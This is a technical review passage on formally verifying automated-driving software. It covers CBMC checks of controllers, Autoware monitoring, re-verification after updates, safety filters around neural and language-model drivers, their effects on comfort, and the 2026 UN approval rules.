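Checking the code itself requires no model of the program. *Code-Level Safety Verification for Automated Driving* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to four cruise controllers, and *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) adds three lane-keeping controllers. None of these controllers chooses manoeuvres. The industry uses controllers of these types, but the researchers took theirs from the literature and implemented them in C++, so the code did not come from a production car.

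The tool is CBMC, a bounded model checker for C and C++ programs. It turns the code into a logical formula and searches for inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions but break an assertion. An assertion is a condition that must be true at a given point in the program. "Bounded" means CBMC follows loops for a limited number of iterations, here 1,000. It also looks for programming errors such as numbers that grow too large for the memory assigned to them.

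The path from requirement to assertion is easiest to follow for cruise control. The requirement is to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. In the 2025 study, this becomes two limits on the gap h, in metres, and the car's own speed v, in m/s:

h ≥ 5 and h / v ≥ 0.8

Asserting these limits after each step is not enough, because in some states the car meets them but cannot keep meeting them. Suppose it travels at 30 m/s, 24 metres behind a car moving at a steady 20 m/s, so the time gap is exactly 0.8 seconds. The controller acts every 0.2 seconds and can brake at no more than 4 m/s². Even at full braking, the next step brings the speed to 29.2 m/s and the gap to 22.08 metres, a time gap of about 0.76 seconds.

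Nenchev and colleagues therefore first compute a safe set S. From any state in S, some permitted acceleration keeps the car in S, whatever the car ahead does within its assumed limits. The check then looks like this, slightly simplified:

assume( state is in S )

assume( −2 ≤ a_front ≤ 1 )

a = Control( state )

assert( next state is in S )

Here a_front is the acceleration of the car ahead in m/s², Control is the program under test, and the equations of motion give the next state. Checking one step is enough, because if the controller keeps every state in S inside S for one step, it also does so for the next step, and so on indefinitely.

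| Controller | Lines of code | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: proportional | 10 | Fault | 3.0 |
| Cruise control: nonlinear | 15 | Fault | 5.1 |
| Cruise control: model-predictive | 5,521 | Verified | 6.1 |
| Cruise control: neural network | 1,672 | Fault | 21.4 |
| Lane keeping: proportional-integral | 8 | Fault | 2.5 |
| Lane keeping: geometric | 12 | Fault | 4.9 |
| Lane keeping: model-predictive | 1,521 | Verified | 7.8 |

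CBMC alone reached its one-hour limit on the neural network, and the researchers needed a separate network verifier to find the fault. In the cruise-control counterexamples, the car ahead brakes as hard as the model allows, and the controller does not brake hard enough for the gap between the cars.

The two verified controllers plan several steps ahead using the same equations and limits as the specification, so their success is not surprising. The proof is still useful because it covers thousands of lines of code that a software tool generated from the design. The failures of the two simplest cruise controllers are harder to interpret because the printed formulas for these controllers look wrong. The first formula would speed up a car that is already going too fast, and the second would make a car brake harder the further it is from the car ahead. These may be misprints, but if the tested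 code contained the same errors, little can be learned from the failures about controllers of these types.

The size of the safe set also affects the result. In the 2024 study, the nonlinear controller passed with the smallest safe set and failed with larger ones, because a larger set contains more difficult starting states. An approval authority should therefore ask how much of the operational design domain the safe set covers.

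### When an assumption is wrong

The second line of the check assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 2 m/s². Real cars can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 24 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 2 m/s² and the automated car responds at once with 4 m/s², the gap grows. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the same response leads to a collision after about 3.5 seconds, with a difference in speed of about 50 km/h. The proof is still valid, because it covers only braking up to 2 m/s², but it does not protect passengers in this kind of emergency, where they would most want protection.

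Contradictory assumptions are even worse. Suppose an engineer enters a minimum speed of 40, meaning km/h, and a maximum of 36, meaning m/s. No speed satisfies both limits, so CBMC reports success without examining any states. An engineer can detect this by placing an always-false assertion after the assumptions. If CBMC doesn't report that the assertion fails, the assumptions contradict each other.

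The studies by Nenchev and colleagues also assume perfect perception. The assertion cannot reveal a wrongly reported gap, since it uses the same report.

None of the properties they verified expresses a human-factor objective. The limits on gap and lane position concern safety, and comfort appears only in the design of some controllers. The nonlinear one, for instance, uses 1.5 m/s² as its comfortable rate of braking. A comfort limit would be easy to write as an assertion. At five steps a second, a jerk limit of 2 m/s³ becomes:

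assert( |a − a_previous| ≤ 0.4 )

Recomputing the safe set S would be the harder part. With the jerk limit, the car would need ten steps, or two seconds, to reach full braking, so S would have to account for the previous acceleration and exclude many states that are safe without the limit.

### Autoware: a proof and a monitor

The Autoware controller that Ishii verified follows a planned trajectory and does not choose manoeuvres. The proof covers every motion of a simplified model, and a monitor checks whether the real software behaved like that model during a particular drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also separates the safety proof of its model, which is based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the question of when that proof applies to the running car. A tool called ModelPlex generated that study's monitors automatically, whereas Ishii wrote one by hand.

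The monitor checks a starting condition at the beginning of each stretch of driving and two further conditions at every step. One of these concerns steering. Let the target point lie x metres ahead and y metres to the left, let k be the curvature of the car's path, and let ε be the permitted error in position. The main part of the condition is:

| k ( x² + y² − ε² ) / 2 − y | < ε

Suppose the target is 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, and ε is 0.2 metres. An arc with a radius of 50.5 metres leads exactly to the target. A radius of 60 metres gives a value of about 0.16 and passes, but a radius of 70 metres gives 0.28 and fails. The other condition requires the acceleration to be within its assumed limits and the remaining distance to be long enough for the car to reach the target speed.

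Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in a simple simulator and a more realistic one. At tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the car met its target on every stretch the monitor passed. When a stretch met the starting condition but broke one of the others, the car missed the target in 84% of cases in the simple simulator and 90% in the realistic one, so most of these alarms were correct. With the speed tolerance widened to 3.2 m/s, these figures fell to 25% and 43%, so most alarms were false.

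The choice of tolerance also determines how much of the driving the proof covers. With a position tolerance of 0.05 metres, only 63.9% of stretches in the simple simulator and 43.7% in the realistic one met all the conditions and reached the target. The analysis excludes 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the realistic one that produced no log because planning or control failed.

The monitor also revealed that the software exceeds its configured acceleration limit. The limit is 1 m/s² in either direction, but the logs contain values of up to 2.5 m/s², so a proof that assumed the configured limit would not apply to the real software. Ishii set the model's limit to 1.5 m/s², which covers most of these outliers, and the monitor reports the rest as violations. To further link the model to the code, Ishii proved on paper that the simplified model covers a more detailed description of the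 controller, but that description treats the calculation of acceleration as a black box.

None of the verified properties expresses a human-factor objective. They concern position and speed, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work. A controller that follows the planner's trajectory to within 0.2 metres meets its specification even if that trajectory runs through a pedestrian.

### Repeating proofs after software updates

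A proof applies to one version of the software. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of safety-critical automotive software already review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards. These checks are not formal proofs, but if proofs became part of this routine, they would have to be repeated for every change. Durand (2021) concludes in *Model Checking AUTOSAR Components with CBMC* that repeated verification runs make an automated tool chain necessary.

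König and colleagues agreed on acceptable run times for this routine: about 2 minutes for each proposed change, about 4 hours for a nightly check, and 5 days or more for a release. They measured both bounded search, which can find faults but cannot prove there are none, and unbounded search, which can do both.

| Other cars in the model | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to about 1 minute | 30 seconds |
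| 2 | up to about 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | up to about 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | up to about 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | not reported |

Developers could run the bounded search on every change and the unbounded search only before releases, though the unbounded search will probably take longer than the averages indicate. Those averages leave out runs that did not finish, some of which went on for weeks. The planner also still contained its faults, so each run could stop at a counterexample, and proving a corrected planner safe might take longer. Small changes to the code could also double or triple the run time.

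How much work an update creates for engineers depends on which parts of the proof it affects. With the hand-written models of Selvaraj and colleagues, engineers must update each model whenever the program changes, and missing a change invalidates the result. With CBMC, they can rerun the check on new code within minutes and reuse the safe sets, which took up to 6 minutes each to compute. They need new safe sets only if the car's motion or its limits change, for example if towing a trailer means it can no longer brake at 4 m/s². For Autoware, a new version of the controller requires new monitoring runs, but no new proof if the model stays the same.

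Contracts can limit the work further. If an engineer changes one procedure and it still fulfils its contract, the proofs of the procedures that call it remain valid. However, writing the contracts takes considerable effort, as *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports for two modules of truck software at Scania. For one module, the written requirements were so poor that the researchers struggled to turn them into contracts. The requirements also relied on unstated assumptions about how Scania's programmers write code, and an update could easily break such assumptions.

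Proofs can become outdated even if the driving software stays the same. Ishii's model slightly modifies one that other researchers had verified in 2019, but their proofs used commands that recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer offer, so Ishii had to prove the properties from scratch. An update to another component can also invalidate a proof without changing the verified code. If new camera software reports the gap to the car ahead 0.3 seconds late, the cruise controller still passes every CBMC check, but the assumption of perfect perception becomes less accurate. Developers therefore need to record each proof's assumptions about other components, so that a change to the camera software also triggers a review of the cruise controller's proof.

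## Checking the choices of neural networks and language models

Nenchev and colleagues checked seven controllers with CBMC, which ran out of time only on the neural network. A network's code consists of simple arithmetic on thousands or millions of learned numbers, called weights, and no single weight has a meaning that an engineer could look up. When a BDI agent brakes, its record shows that it lost the belief "safe" and which plan this triggered, whereas a network has no entry for "safe" and no plan with a guard. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that driving specifications refer to pedestrians, lanes and right of way, but the internal values of a network do not correspond to these terms. A property such as "the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe" therefore refers to nothing in the network.

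Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. The trajectory need not follow from this text, even though the text looks like a list of beliefs. *Drive the Thoughts* treats the text as another output to check while the car drives, and reports that the text's reliability varies with the kind of driving decision.

Engineers can either prove a property of a neural network's outputs for a whole range of inputs before the car drives, or leave the network unexamined and check each action it outputs before the car carries it out.

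### SanDRA: from a ranked list to a checked action

In *SanDRA*, a language model proposes the actions and reachability analysis checks them. Each decision goes through these steps:

1. A program describes the scene in words, including the road type, the car's speed, and the position and speed of nearby vehicles. The text can also contain a passenger's command, such as "drive faster".
2. The language model returns three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst. Each pair combines a speed action with a lane action.
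3. A fixed table translates each pair into a temporal-logic formula, to which the program can add formalised traffic rules.
4. Reachability analysis computes the states that the car could reach while it satisfies the formula and stays clear of other vehicles. If no such state remains at some time step, the pair fails.
5. The car carries out the first pair that passes. If none passes, or the language model answers too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory, for example to a standstill.

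The table of actions is short. Here *a* is the acceleration in m/s², and G and F are again "always" and "eventually".

| Action | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep speed | G ( −0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2 ) |
| Accelerate | G ( a > 0.2 ) |
| Decelerate | G ( a < −0.2 ) |
| Stop | F G standstill |
| Follow lane | G in_current_lane |
| Change to the left or right lane | F G in_adjacent_lane |

In *SanDRA* the language model only picks from a list, and a fixed table supplies the logic, so the model cannot get the logic wrong. Such errors are common elsewhere: *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which language models correctly translated ordinary sentences into a formal planning language in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. The table's definitions are rather loose, though. A car counts as being in a lane if any part of it overlaps that lane, so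 a car straddling the line satisfies both "follow lane" and "change lane", even though the driver behind would find its position hard to interpret.

In one published example, a car approaches a German junction at 7.7 m/s, and its passenger has asked it to drive faster. The language model, GPT-4o, ranks "accelerate and move right" first, "keep speed and move right" second, and "decelerate and follow the lane" third. The first choice fails because the vehicle ahead occupies all the remaining space, leaving the reachable set empty after 2.4 seconds. The second choice also fails. The third passes at first, but fails once the check includes German traffic rules, because the car is going too fast to keep the legal safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. Since no choice passes, the car makes a fail-safe stop.

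The check is more trustworthy when it rejects an action than when it accepts one. It models the car as a point that can accelerate within fixed limits, so the computed set contains every motion the real car can make and some it cannot. If the set is empty, the action is certainly impossible under the assumptions, but if it is not, the real car may still be unable to follow any path inside it. A motion planner has to find a path the car can follow, and if it fails, safety depends on the fail-safe trajectory.

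### What SanDRA assumes about other road users

The analysis requires a prediction of where other vehicles will be, which can be either their most likely trajectories or a set-based prediction. In the driving simulations, the most likely trajectories assumed that every vehicle kept its present velocity. The set-based prediction covers every position a vehicle could reach within assumed limits, such as a maximum acceleration of 12 m/s². Only the set-based prediction supports a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if other drivers keep to the assumed rules and the autonomous vehicle starts in a safe state, from which a fail-safe trajectory exists.

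Both versions take the positions of other vehicles as given. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which also checks trajectories before execution, first tries to correct perception errors, because a missed vehicle can let a dangerous trajectory pass the check and a falsely detected one can trigger a needless recovery manoeuvre. A bound on perception errors, like the one Cleaveland and colleagues compute, would have to come from a separate analysis.

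### SanDRA's results

The researchers first tested the system on 800 urban scenes from MONA, a dataset of recorded traffic. At least one of the three suggestions passed the check in 99.8% of scenes on average. After they fine-tuned the language models on highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic, more than 99% of first suggestions passed. These figures are less impressive because the standard check looked only one second ahead (at the stated time step of 0.04 seconds) and used the recorded movements of the other vehicles, which a real car could not know in advance. The tests also left out the traffic rules, because many of the recorded drivers broke them.

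GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 77 metres. A small version of the open model Qwen3 took 0.67 seconds on a desktop computer, and the safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all twelve combinations of actions without a language model was also faster than waiting for one to answer. The language model, which the system relies on for judgement, was therefore its slowest part.

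The researchers ran 30 driving simulations in each of three motorway settings with different traffic densities. They compared their system with DiLu, a language-model driver without a formal check. The ranges below cover the three settings.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps that obey the abrupt-braking rule, out of 30 | Fail-safe steps | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 14.7–24.4 | – | 95–117 m |
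| Most likely predictions | 73–83% | 19.5–21.7 | 6.5–7.3% | 94–114 m |
| Most likely predictions and traffic rules | 97–100% | 26.3–27.2 | 25.0–26.1% | 68–84 m |
| Set-based predictions | 100% | 13.7–16.2 | 3.8–7.9% | 86–114 m |
| Set-based predictions and traffic rules | 100% | 23.3–25.3 | 25.8–26.9% | 70–86 m |

Set-based prediction prevented every collision, as expected from the theory. But each run lasted six seconds, so the 90 runs add up to only nine minutes of driving. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so the researchers used a stronger version of its "slower" command. The runs therefore did not test the fail-safe trajectory on which the long-term guarantee depends.

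### Proofs about end-to-end steering

An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into driving commands, so there is no separate decision to check. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to prove that such networks still steer well in fog, at night and in low sun. They trained four small networks in the simulator CARLA, two for a motorway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, one network learned from clear images only and the other from all conditions. The networks have 5,152 to 101,888 units and control only the steering, while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph.

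For each of many positions along the road, the researchers rendered a clear image and an image in, say, fog. They then defined a family of blends:

x(s) = x_clear + s ( x_fog − x_clear )

The strength s runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for full fog. Their method, bound propagation, passes this whole range through the network at once. For example, if a unit computes max(0, 3s − 1), its output lies between 0 and 2, and the next layer starts from that range. The final range contains every steering angle the network could produce for any blend. It may be wider than the true range, so the researchers split the family into 16 pieces and bounded each separately.

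The requirement is that fog must change the network's steering by less than 0.84 degrees, averaged over the route, compared with its steering on the clear images. The researchers derived this limit from the 67 centimetres of room on either side of the car and the assumption that a steering error lasts 1.85 seconds.

| Network and road | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images, motorway | Certified | Not certified | Not certified |
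| All conditions, motorway | Certified | Certified | Certified |
| Clear images, arterial | Not certified | Not certified | Not certified |
| All conditions, arterial | Not certified | Not certified | Certified |

Seven of these twelve cases remained unproved. (The paper also counts four certificates for clear weather, but these compare the clear image with itself and are trivially true.) In five of the seven, the car left its lane in simulation. In the other two, fog and night on the arterial road, it stayed in its lane. The method did not prove these two because it lets the strength differ at every position, and some of the resulting patterns break the limit. Allowing this variation is reasonable because real fog comes in patches, although they would seldom form the worst possible pattern.

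"Certified", in the technical sense used here, does not mean that the car will stay in its lane, because the average over a whole route can hide a large error in one place. The arterial road has 133 positions, each representing 1.6 seconds of driving. If fog shifted the steering by ten times the limit at two neighbouring positions and not at all elsewhere, the average shift would be 15% of the limit, but the car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds.

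The paper's results suggest that this is a real problem. For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, the average change was 69% of the limit in full fog and 37% in full low sun, yet the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the average exceeds the limit at intermediate strengths, and present this as a failure hidden between the test cases. But the car left its lane at full strength, where the average was within the limit. Even if the bound is correct, the average change may be a poor proxy for lane keeping. The researchers had tried limiting the change in the worst single image instead, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly. Limiting the average over each stretch of a few seconds might work better.

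### A neural driver that fails its proof

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) links a neural network to a proof about a car's motion. The researchers first proved that a car in a single lane never hits the car ahead if it follows a rule much like the one in Loos and colleagues' proof, braking whenever waiting until the next control cycle would leave it unable to stop in time. The proof allows reaction time and braking power to vary within limits. A tool then turned the rule into a formula over the network's inputs and outputs, which the researchers used to verify the network, override its unsafe actions, and restrict its choices.

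The network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. Verification checks whether, in any state from which the car can still stop in time, the network could choose an action that breaks the rule. It found 14,917 regions of counterexamples for a network trained in the simulator highway-env. The researchers then trained a smaller network and exposed it to many more emergency stops. This network completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but verification still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations started from them produced thousands of crashes.

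The formula was also useful as a runtime check. When the car ahead braked hard, the original network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. It never crashed when a monitor replaced its unsafe actions with braking, or when a shield removed the actions that weren't permitted and picked the most probable of the rest. An unsafe network can be part of a safe system if the check is correct and the car behaves as the model assumes.

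That last condition is hard to meet even in a simulator. In highway-env's standard configuration for this task, the "brake" command only lowers a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s when given that command. The simulator's other cars also rarely brake hard, so a network's training there includes few of the emergencies that matter most. *SanDRA* used the same simulator and the same model of other drivers, so its runs probably contained few emergencies too.

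### A rollout in a learned model

In *Reason–Imagine–Act*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) also check a language model's proposals before the car acts, and call this verification. Their language model picks a type of action, such as speeding up or changing lanes, and the system generates a few versions of it, from gentle to strong. A world model, a neural network trained to predict how traffic will develop, then simulates one second of driving for each version. Each simulation, called a rollout, gets penalty points if the car drifts sideways or comes within 8 metres of another road user, with 100 extra points below 3 metres. The system carries out the version with the fewest points.

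The researchers ran 1,000 trips in CARLA with and without the world model.

| | Without world model | With world model |
|---|---|---|
| Destination reached | 30.2% | 51.1% |
| Average share of route completed | 61.2% | 80.1% |
| Trips with a collision | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Hard-braking events per route | 207 | 25 |
| High-jerk events per route | 88 | 55 |

The car got further and braked hard much less often. Collisions occurred on two trips against four, a difference that could easily be chance. The scoring has no term for comfort, so the smoother ride is a side effect of choosing actions that keep more distance.

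None of this is a proof, because a rollout contains only one predicted future, whereas reachability analysis covers everything another driver could do within stated limits. On test data, the world model's predicted position after one second was wrong by 0.85 metres on average, but the error in a single case can be larger. If the car ahead unexpectedly brakes at 8 m/s², after one second it will be 4 metres further back than the model predicted. A predicted distance of 8 metres, which incurs no penalty points, would then be only 4 metres.

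Even a perfect prediction would not be enough, because one second is too short. Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary car 24 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, after one second it will be 9 metres away and still receive no penalty. But it needs 14 metres to stop at 8 m/s², so braking can no longer prevent the collision. The system's separate emergency rules might intervene in time. *SanDRA* also checks only a few seconds ahead at most, but it avoids this problem by requiring a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a state where the car can remain safe.

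### A safe filter and an unpleasant ride

All these checks concern collisions, distance or lane position, so they can miss passenger discomfort. For example, a hypothetical filter admits every action that cannot lead to a collision and brakes at 6 m/s² whenever it rejects a proposal. A learned driver following a lorry always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The filter lets it accelerate for three seconds, then brakes for one second, and the cycle repeats. The car's speed rises and falls by 6 m/s in each cycle, while the gap to the lorry varies by only 3 metres. No collision is possible, but the passengers experience 900 harsh brakings an hour.

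Real filters show milder forms of this. In the tests by Prebet and colleagues, the network with the monitor never crashed, but it was braking or accelerating the whole time. In the *SanDRA* results, the version with set-based predictions alone had no collisions but broke the rule against abrupt braking in about half of all steps.

With traffic rules added, the car obeyed the braking rule in about 80% of steps, but this figure may overstate how well the rules solve that problem. Under the formula, abrupt braking counts as justified whenever the car is carrying out a fail-safe action. In the lightest traffic, adding the rules raised the number of compliant steps from 16.2 to 25.3 out of 30, while the number of fail-safe steps rose from about 1 to about 8. Much of the improvement may therefore be abrupt braking that counts as compliant even though passengers still feel it.

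A comfort constraint would need more than a jerk limit on each action, because the problem with the invented filter is repeated braking. The specification has to cover a longer period, for example by allowing at most two brakings harder than 3 m/s² in any minute. The filter would then need to remember recent brakings, act earlier and keep larger gaps, because gentler braking requires more distance under the safe-distance formula. The emergency manoeuvre must stay exempt, or the car might be forbidden to prevent a crash because it had already braked hard twice in the past minute.

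Making comfort a strict condition can make the ride worse, because each extra condition shrinks the set of permitted actions, and the car makes an emergency stop when none are left. At the German junction, the rule against abrupt braking helped to rule out a moderate slowdown, and the car made an emergency stop. It is better to use comfort to choose among the actions that have passed the safety check. *SanDRA* tests pairs of actions in the language model's order and stops at the first that passes. Since the check is fast, it could test all twelve and choose the gentlest that passes, or rank the passing pairs with a rulebook.

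Courtesy is easier to add in one respect, because the limit on how hard a merge forces the car behind to brake depends only on speeds and distances, which the reachability tool already uses for the safe-distance rule. But as a strict condition, the limit could leave a car waiting at the end of a slip road because no gap in dense traffic meets it, which would be discourteous to the drivers queuing behind.

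### What over-cautious filtering does to people

A filter that blocks unsafe actions can also keep a vehicle from completing its trip. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of software agents that handle transactions, in which a filter stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in 20 without an error or a safety violation. That is a single study from a different field, but Sun and colleagues' car also failed to reach its destination on nearly half of its trips. In *SanDRA*, the traffic rules shortened the distance travelled by 16% to 25% with set-based predictions. Most of those runs started with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so the loss might be smaller in ordinary traffic.

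The best evidence on how people experience a filter comes from car racing. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove in a racing simulator with one of two filters or none. One filter did nothing until the last moment and then took over completely. The other made small corrections earlier and stayed as close as possible to what the driver was doing. It intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its corrections were about 40% smaller on average. Drivers with the gentler filter felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than those with the last-moment filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in collisions. Apparently, the interventions bothered people because they were abrupt, not because they were frequent.

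These participants were steering, so the result may not carry over to passengers. The simulator also did not move, so they could judge smoothness only by sight and by the feel of the controls. Still, two other studies are consistent with the result. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a shield with automatic emergency braking in a simulated car park with pedestrians, and describes a case in which the shield acted earlier and slowed the car more gently. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), a pedestrian in the road made no difference to occupants' comfort when the car drove calmly, but caused the most severe discomfort when it drove dynamically. Some participants said the calm car's timely braking increased their trust.

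Those participants could see why the car was braking. A filter that uses set-based predictions often brakes for something that another driver could do but doesn't, so the passengers see no reason for the braking. They may put up with it if it is gentle, but otherwise they may well conclude that the car is faulty, even though the filter is working as its designers proved it would.

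## What vehicle approval asks for and what a proof can supply

A car needs approval to drive on public roads even if its safety filter works as its designers proved. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for approving automated driving systems. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, and the driving agent is one part of it. The rules cover conditional automation and higher levels, and exclude driver assistance such as the system Eiras designed.

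### Type approval and self-certification

The forum voted twice because two agreements govern vehicle standards and their members only partly overlap. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 agreement. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an agency report in The Korea Herald, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part and supported the rules unanimously. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

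| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical parties | EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Britain | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | Each country decides whether and how to adopt it |
| Recognition of other countries' approvals | Yes | No |

Most countries that apply the 1958 agreement use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. American manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety agency, says that a country that cannot adopt a global regulation tells the forum why in writing. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its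 own law. American safety standards must be specific and objective, but the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them (at least 13 of 62) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an effective date only a month after the vote, which conflicts with the notice.

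The first applicants may have to apply without final guidance. A separate guidance and interpretation document explains the requirements without adding new ones. It may be adopted in March 2027, according to the timetable in *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the UN's papers on vehicle regulation.

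### The evidence a manufacturer must supply

The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service.

A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find and control risks, from development until long after the sale. Internal and external auditors examine it periodically. These processes also affect the value of a proof because they determine who reviews the proof's assumptions and who repeats the proof after a software update.

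The manufacturer must show in a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. It first describes the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system may drive. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the authority judges whether the simulations are credible. The authority can also run its own tests. Under draft guidance from spring 2026 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), these tests may be virtual and may cover conditions inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain.

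After approval, the manufacturer reports accidents, critical situations and system faults to the authorities. It can also track indicators that warn of accidents. The European Commission tested two of these on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). When a crash and an ordinary drive are picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as riskier about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), and time to collision does so about 83% of the time (0.832). The recordings show human drivers, so a manufacturer would have to check that the indicators work as well for an automated car.

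None of these accounts of the rules lists formal verification among the methods. The summaries of the draft guidance do not mention it either, although the full text might. The safety case still leaves room for a proof, because the manufacturer chooses the claims and arguments and then has to support them. A proof alone would probably not be enough. Gardner, a British lawyer, writes in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) that no single validation method is sufficient under the new rules.

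### The competent and careful driver

The standard of a competent and careful driver is not a specification, although it sounds familiar from traffic law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal from May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard. A later draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows approaches based on a reference driver or on a description of good behaviour, with no presumption that either is better. It also calls for care in selecting data about real drivers. Ordinary accident statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could do better than the average and still fall short of a careful person.

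A reference driver is the easier of the two to put into a formula. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. A reference driver who reacts in 1 second and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops after 18.3 metres. If the reaction takes 1.5 seconds, the stop would need 23.3 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. The requirement could read:

G ( ( steps_out ∧ reference_stops ) → ( ¬hit U stopped ) )

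Here "reference_stops" means that the reference driver would stop in time from the same position and speed. Changing the assumed reaction time by half a second changes whether the automated car must avoid this collision. If the reference driver would not stop in time, the car satisfies the formula even without braking. A second formula would have to cover those cases, because the UN draft that Sidley describes also requires the system to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid.

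The comparison also leaves out anticipation. A careful driver slows down beside a parked van before anyone steps out, but in the formula both drivers start at 10 m/s, so the automated car gets no credit for slowing down earlier and no penalty for failing to. A description of good behaviour could include the van, but someone would have to list such situations and choose a speed for each.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which aims at a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The draft of June 2026, on which consultation closed on 9 September, covers behaviour on the road but not handover to the user. Evidence that a driver can safely resume control therefore has to meet other requirements, such as those in Regulation No. 185.

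### Gaze and takeover

Regulation No. 185 addresses the driver's attention through the concept of a "suitably engaged" user. One sign of engagement is that the user looks at the area relevant to driving. A guidance proposal from April 2026 divides that area into the three mirrors, the left and right windows, the windscreen and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, looking at one of these zones may be enough, so a driver could count as engaged after checking only the speedometer.

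In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a stricter test. The user would also have to be physically able to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer of control, and the gaze could cover several zones. An engineer might write it like this:

engaged = in_position ∧ ( zones_seen ≥ 2 ) ∧ responded

"Several" could mean 2, but the requirement also needs a time limit. Without one, a glance at the mirror ten minutes earlier would still count. Even with a limit of, say, 5 seconds, a daydreaming driver can satisfy the part about gaze. Requiring a response helps, because a driver is less likely to produce one by accident.

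The same group proposed a more detailed procedure for switching the system off:

1. The car may announce in advance that a takeover is coming. This does not start the procedure.
2. When the procedure starts, the car suspends any films or games that it offers only during automated driving. It signals to the user through more than one sense until the procedure ends.
3. The system keeps the car under safe control and reduces its own steering and braking gradually as the user takes over. It may increase them again if the car starts to respond unsafely.
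4. If the system requested the takeover and the user is not re-engaging as expected, the warnings escalate.
5. If time runs out and the user is not suitably engaged, the system ends the procedure, explains why and brings the car into a safer condition, such as a standstill. If the user had asked for control, it may simply carry on driving.

These were still proposals in October 2026, but they would suit formal verification well. The published plan for a ready driver in the taxi of Alves and colleagues started a handover without braking, and the third step would close that gap. Two properties worth checking are:

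G ( A release_control → B engaged )

G ( ( time_up ∧ ¬B engaged ) → F≤1 s fallback )

A checker for BDI agents such as AJPF could handle the first. The second combines a belief with a deadline (the one-second limit is invented). Kamali and colleagues' argument for joining AJPF and UPPAAL results does not cover that combination. An engineer could instead include the estimate of engagement in the timed model as an ordinary input, but would then have to show that the agent's program uses the estimate in the same way as the model.

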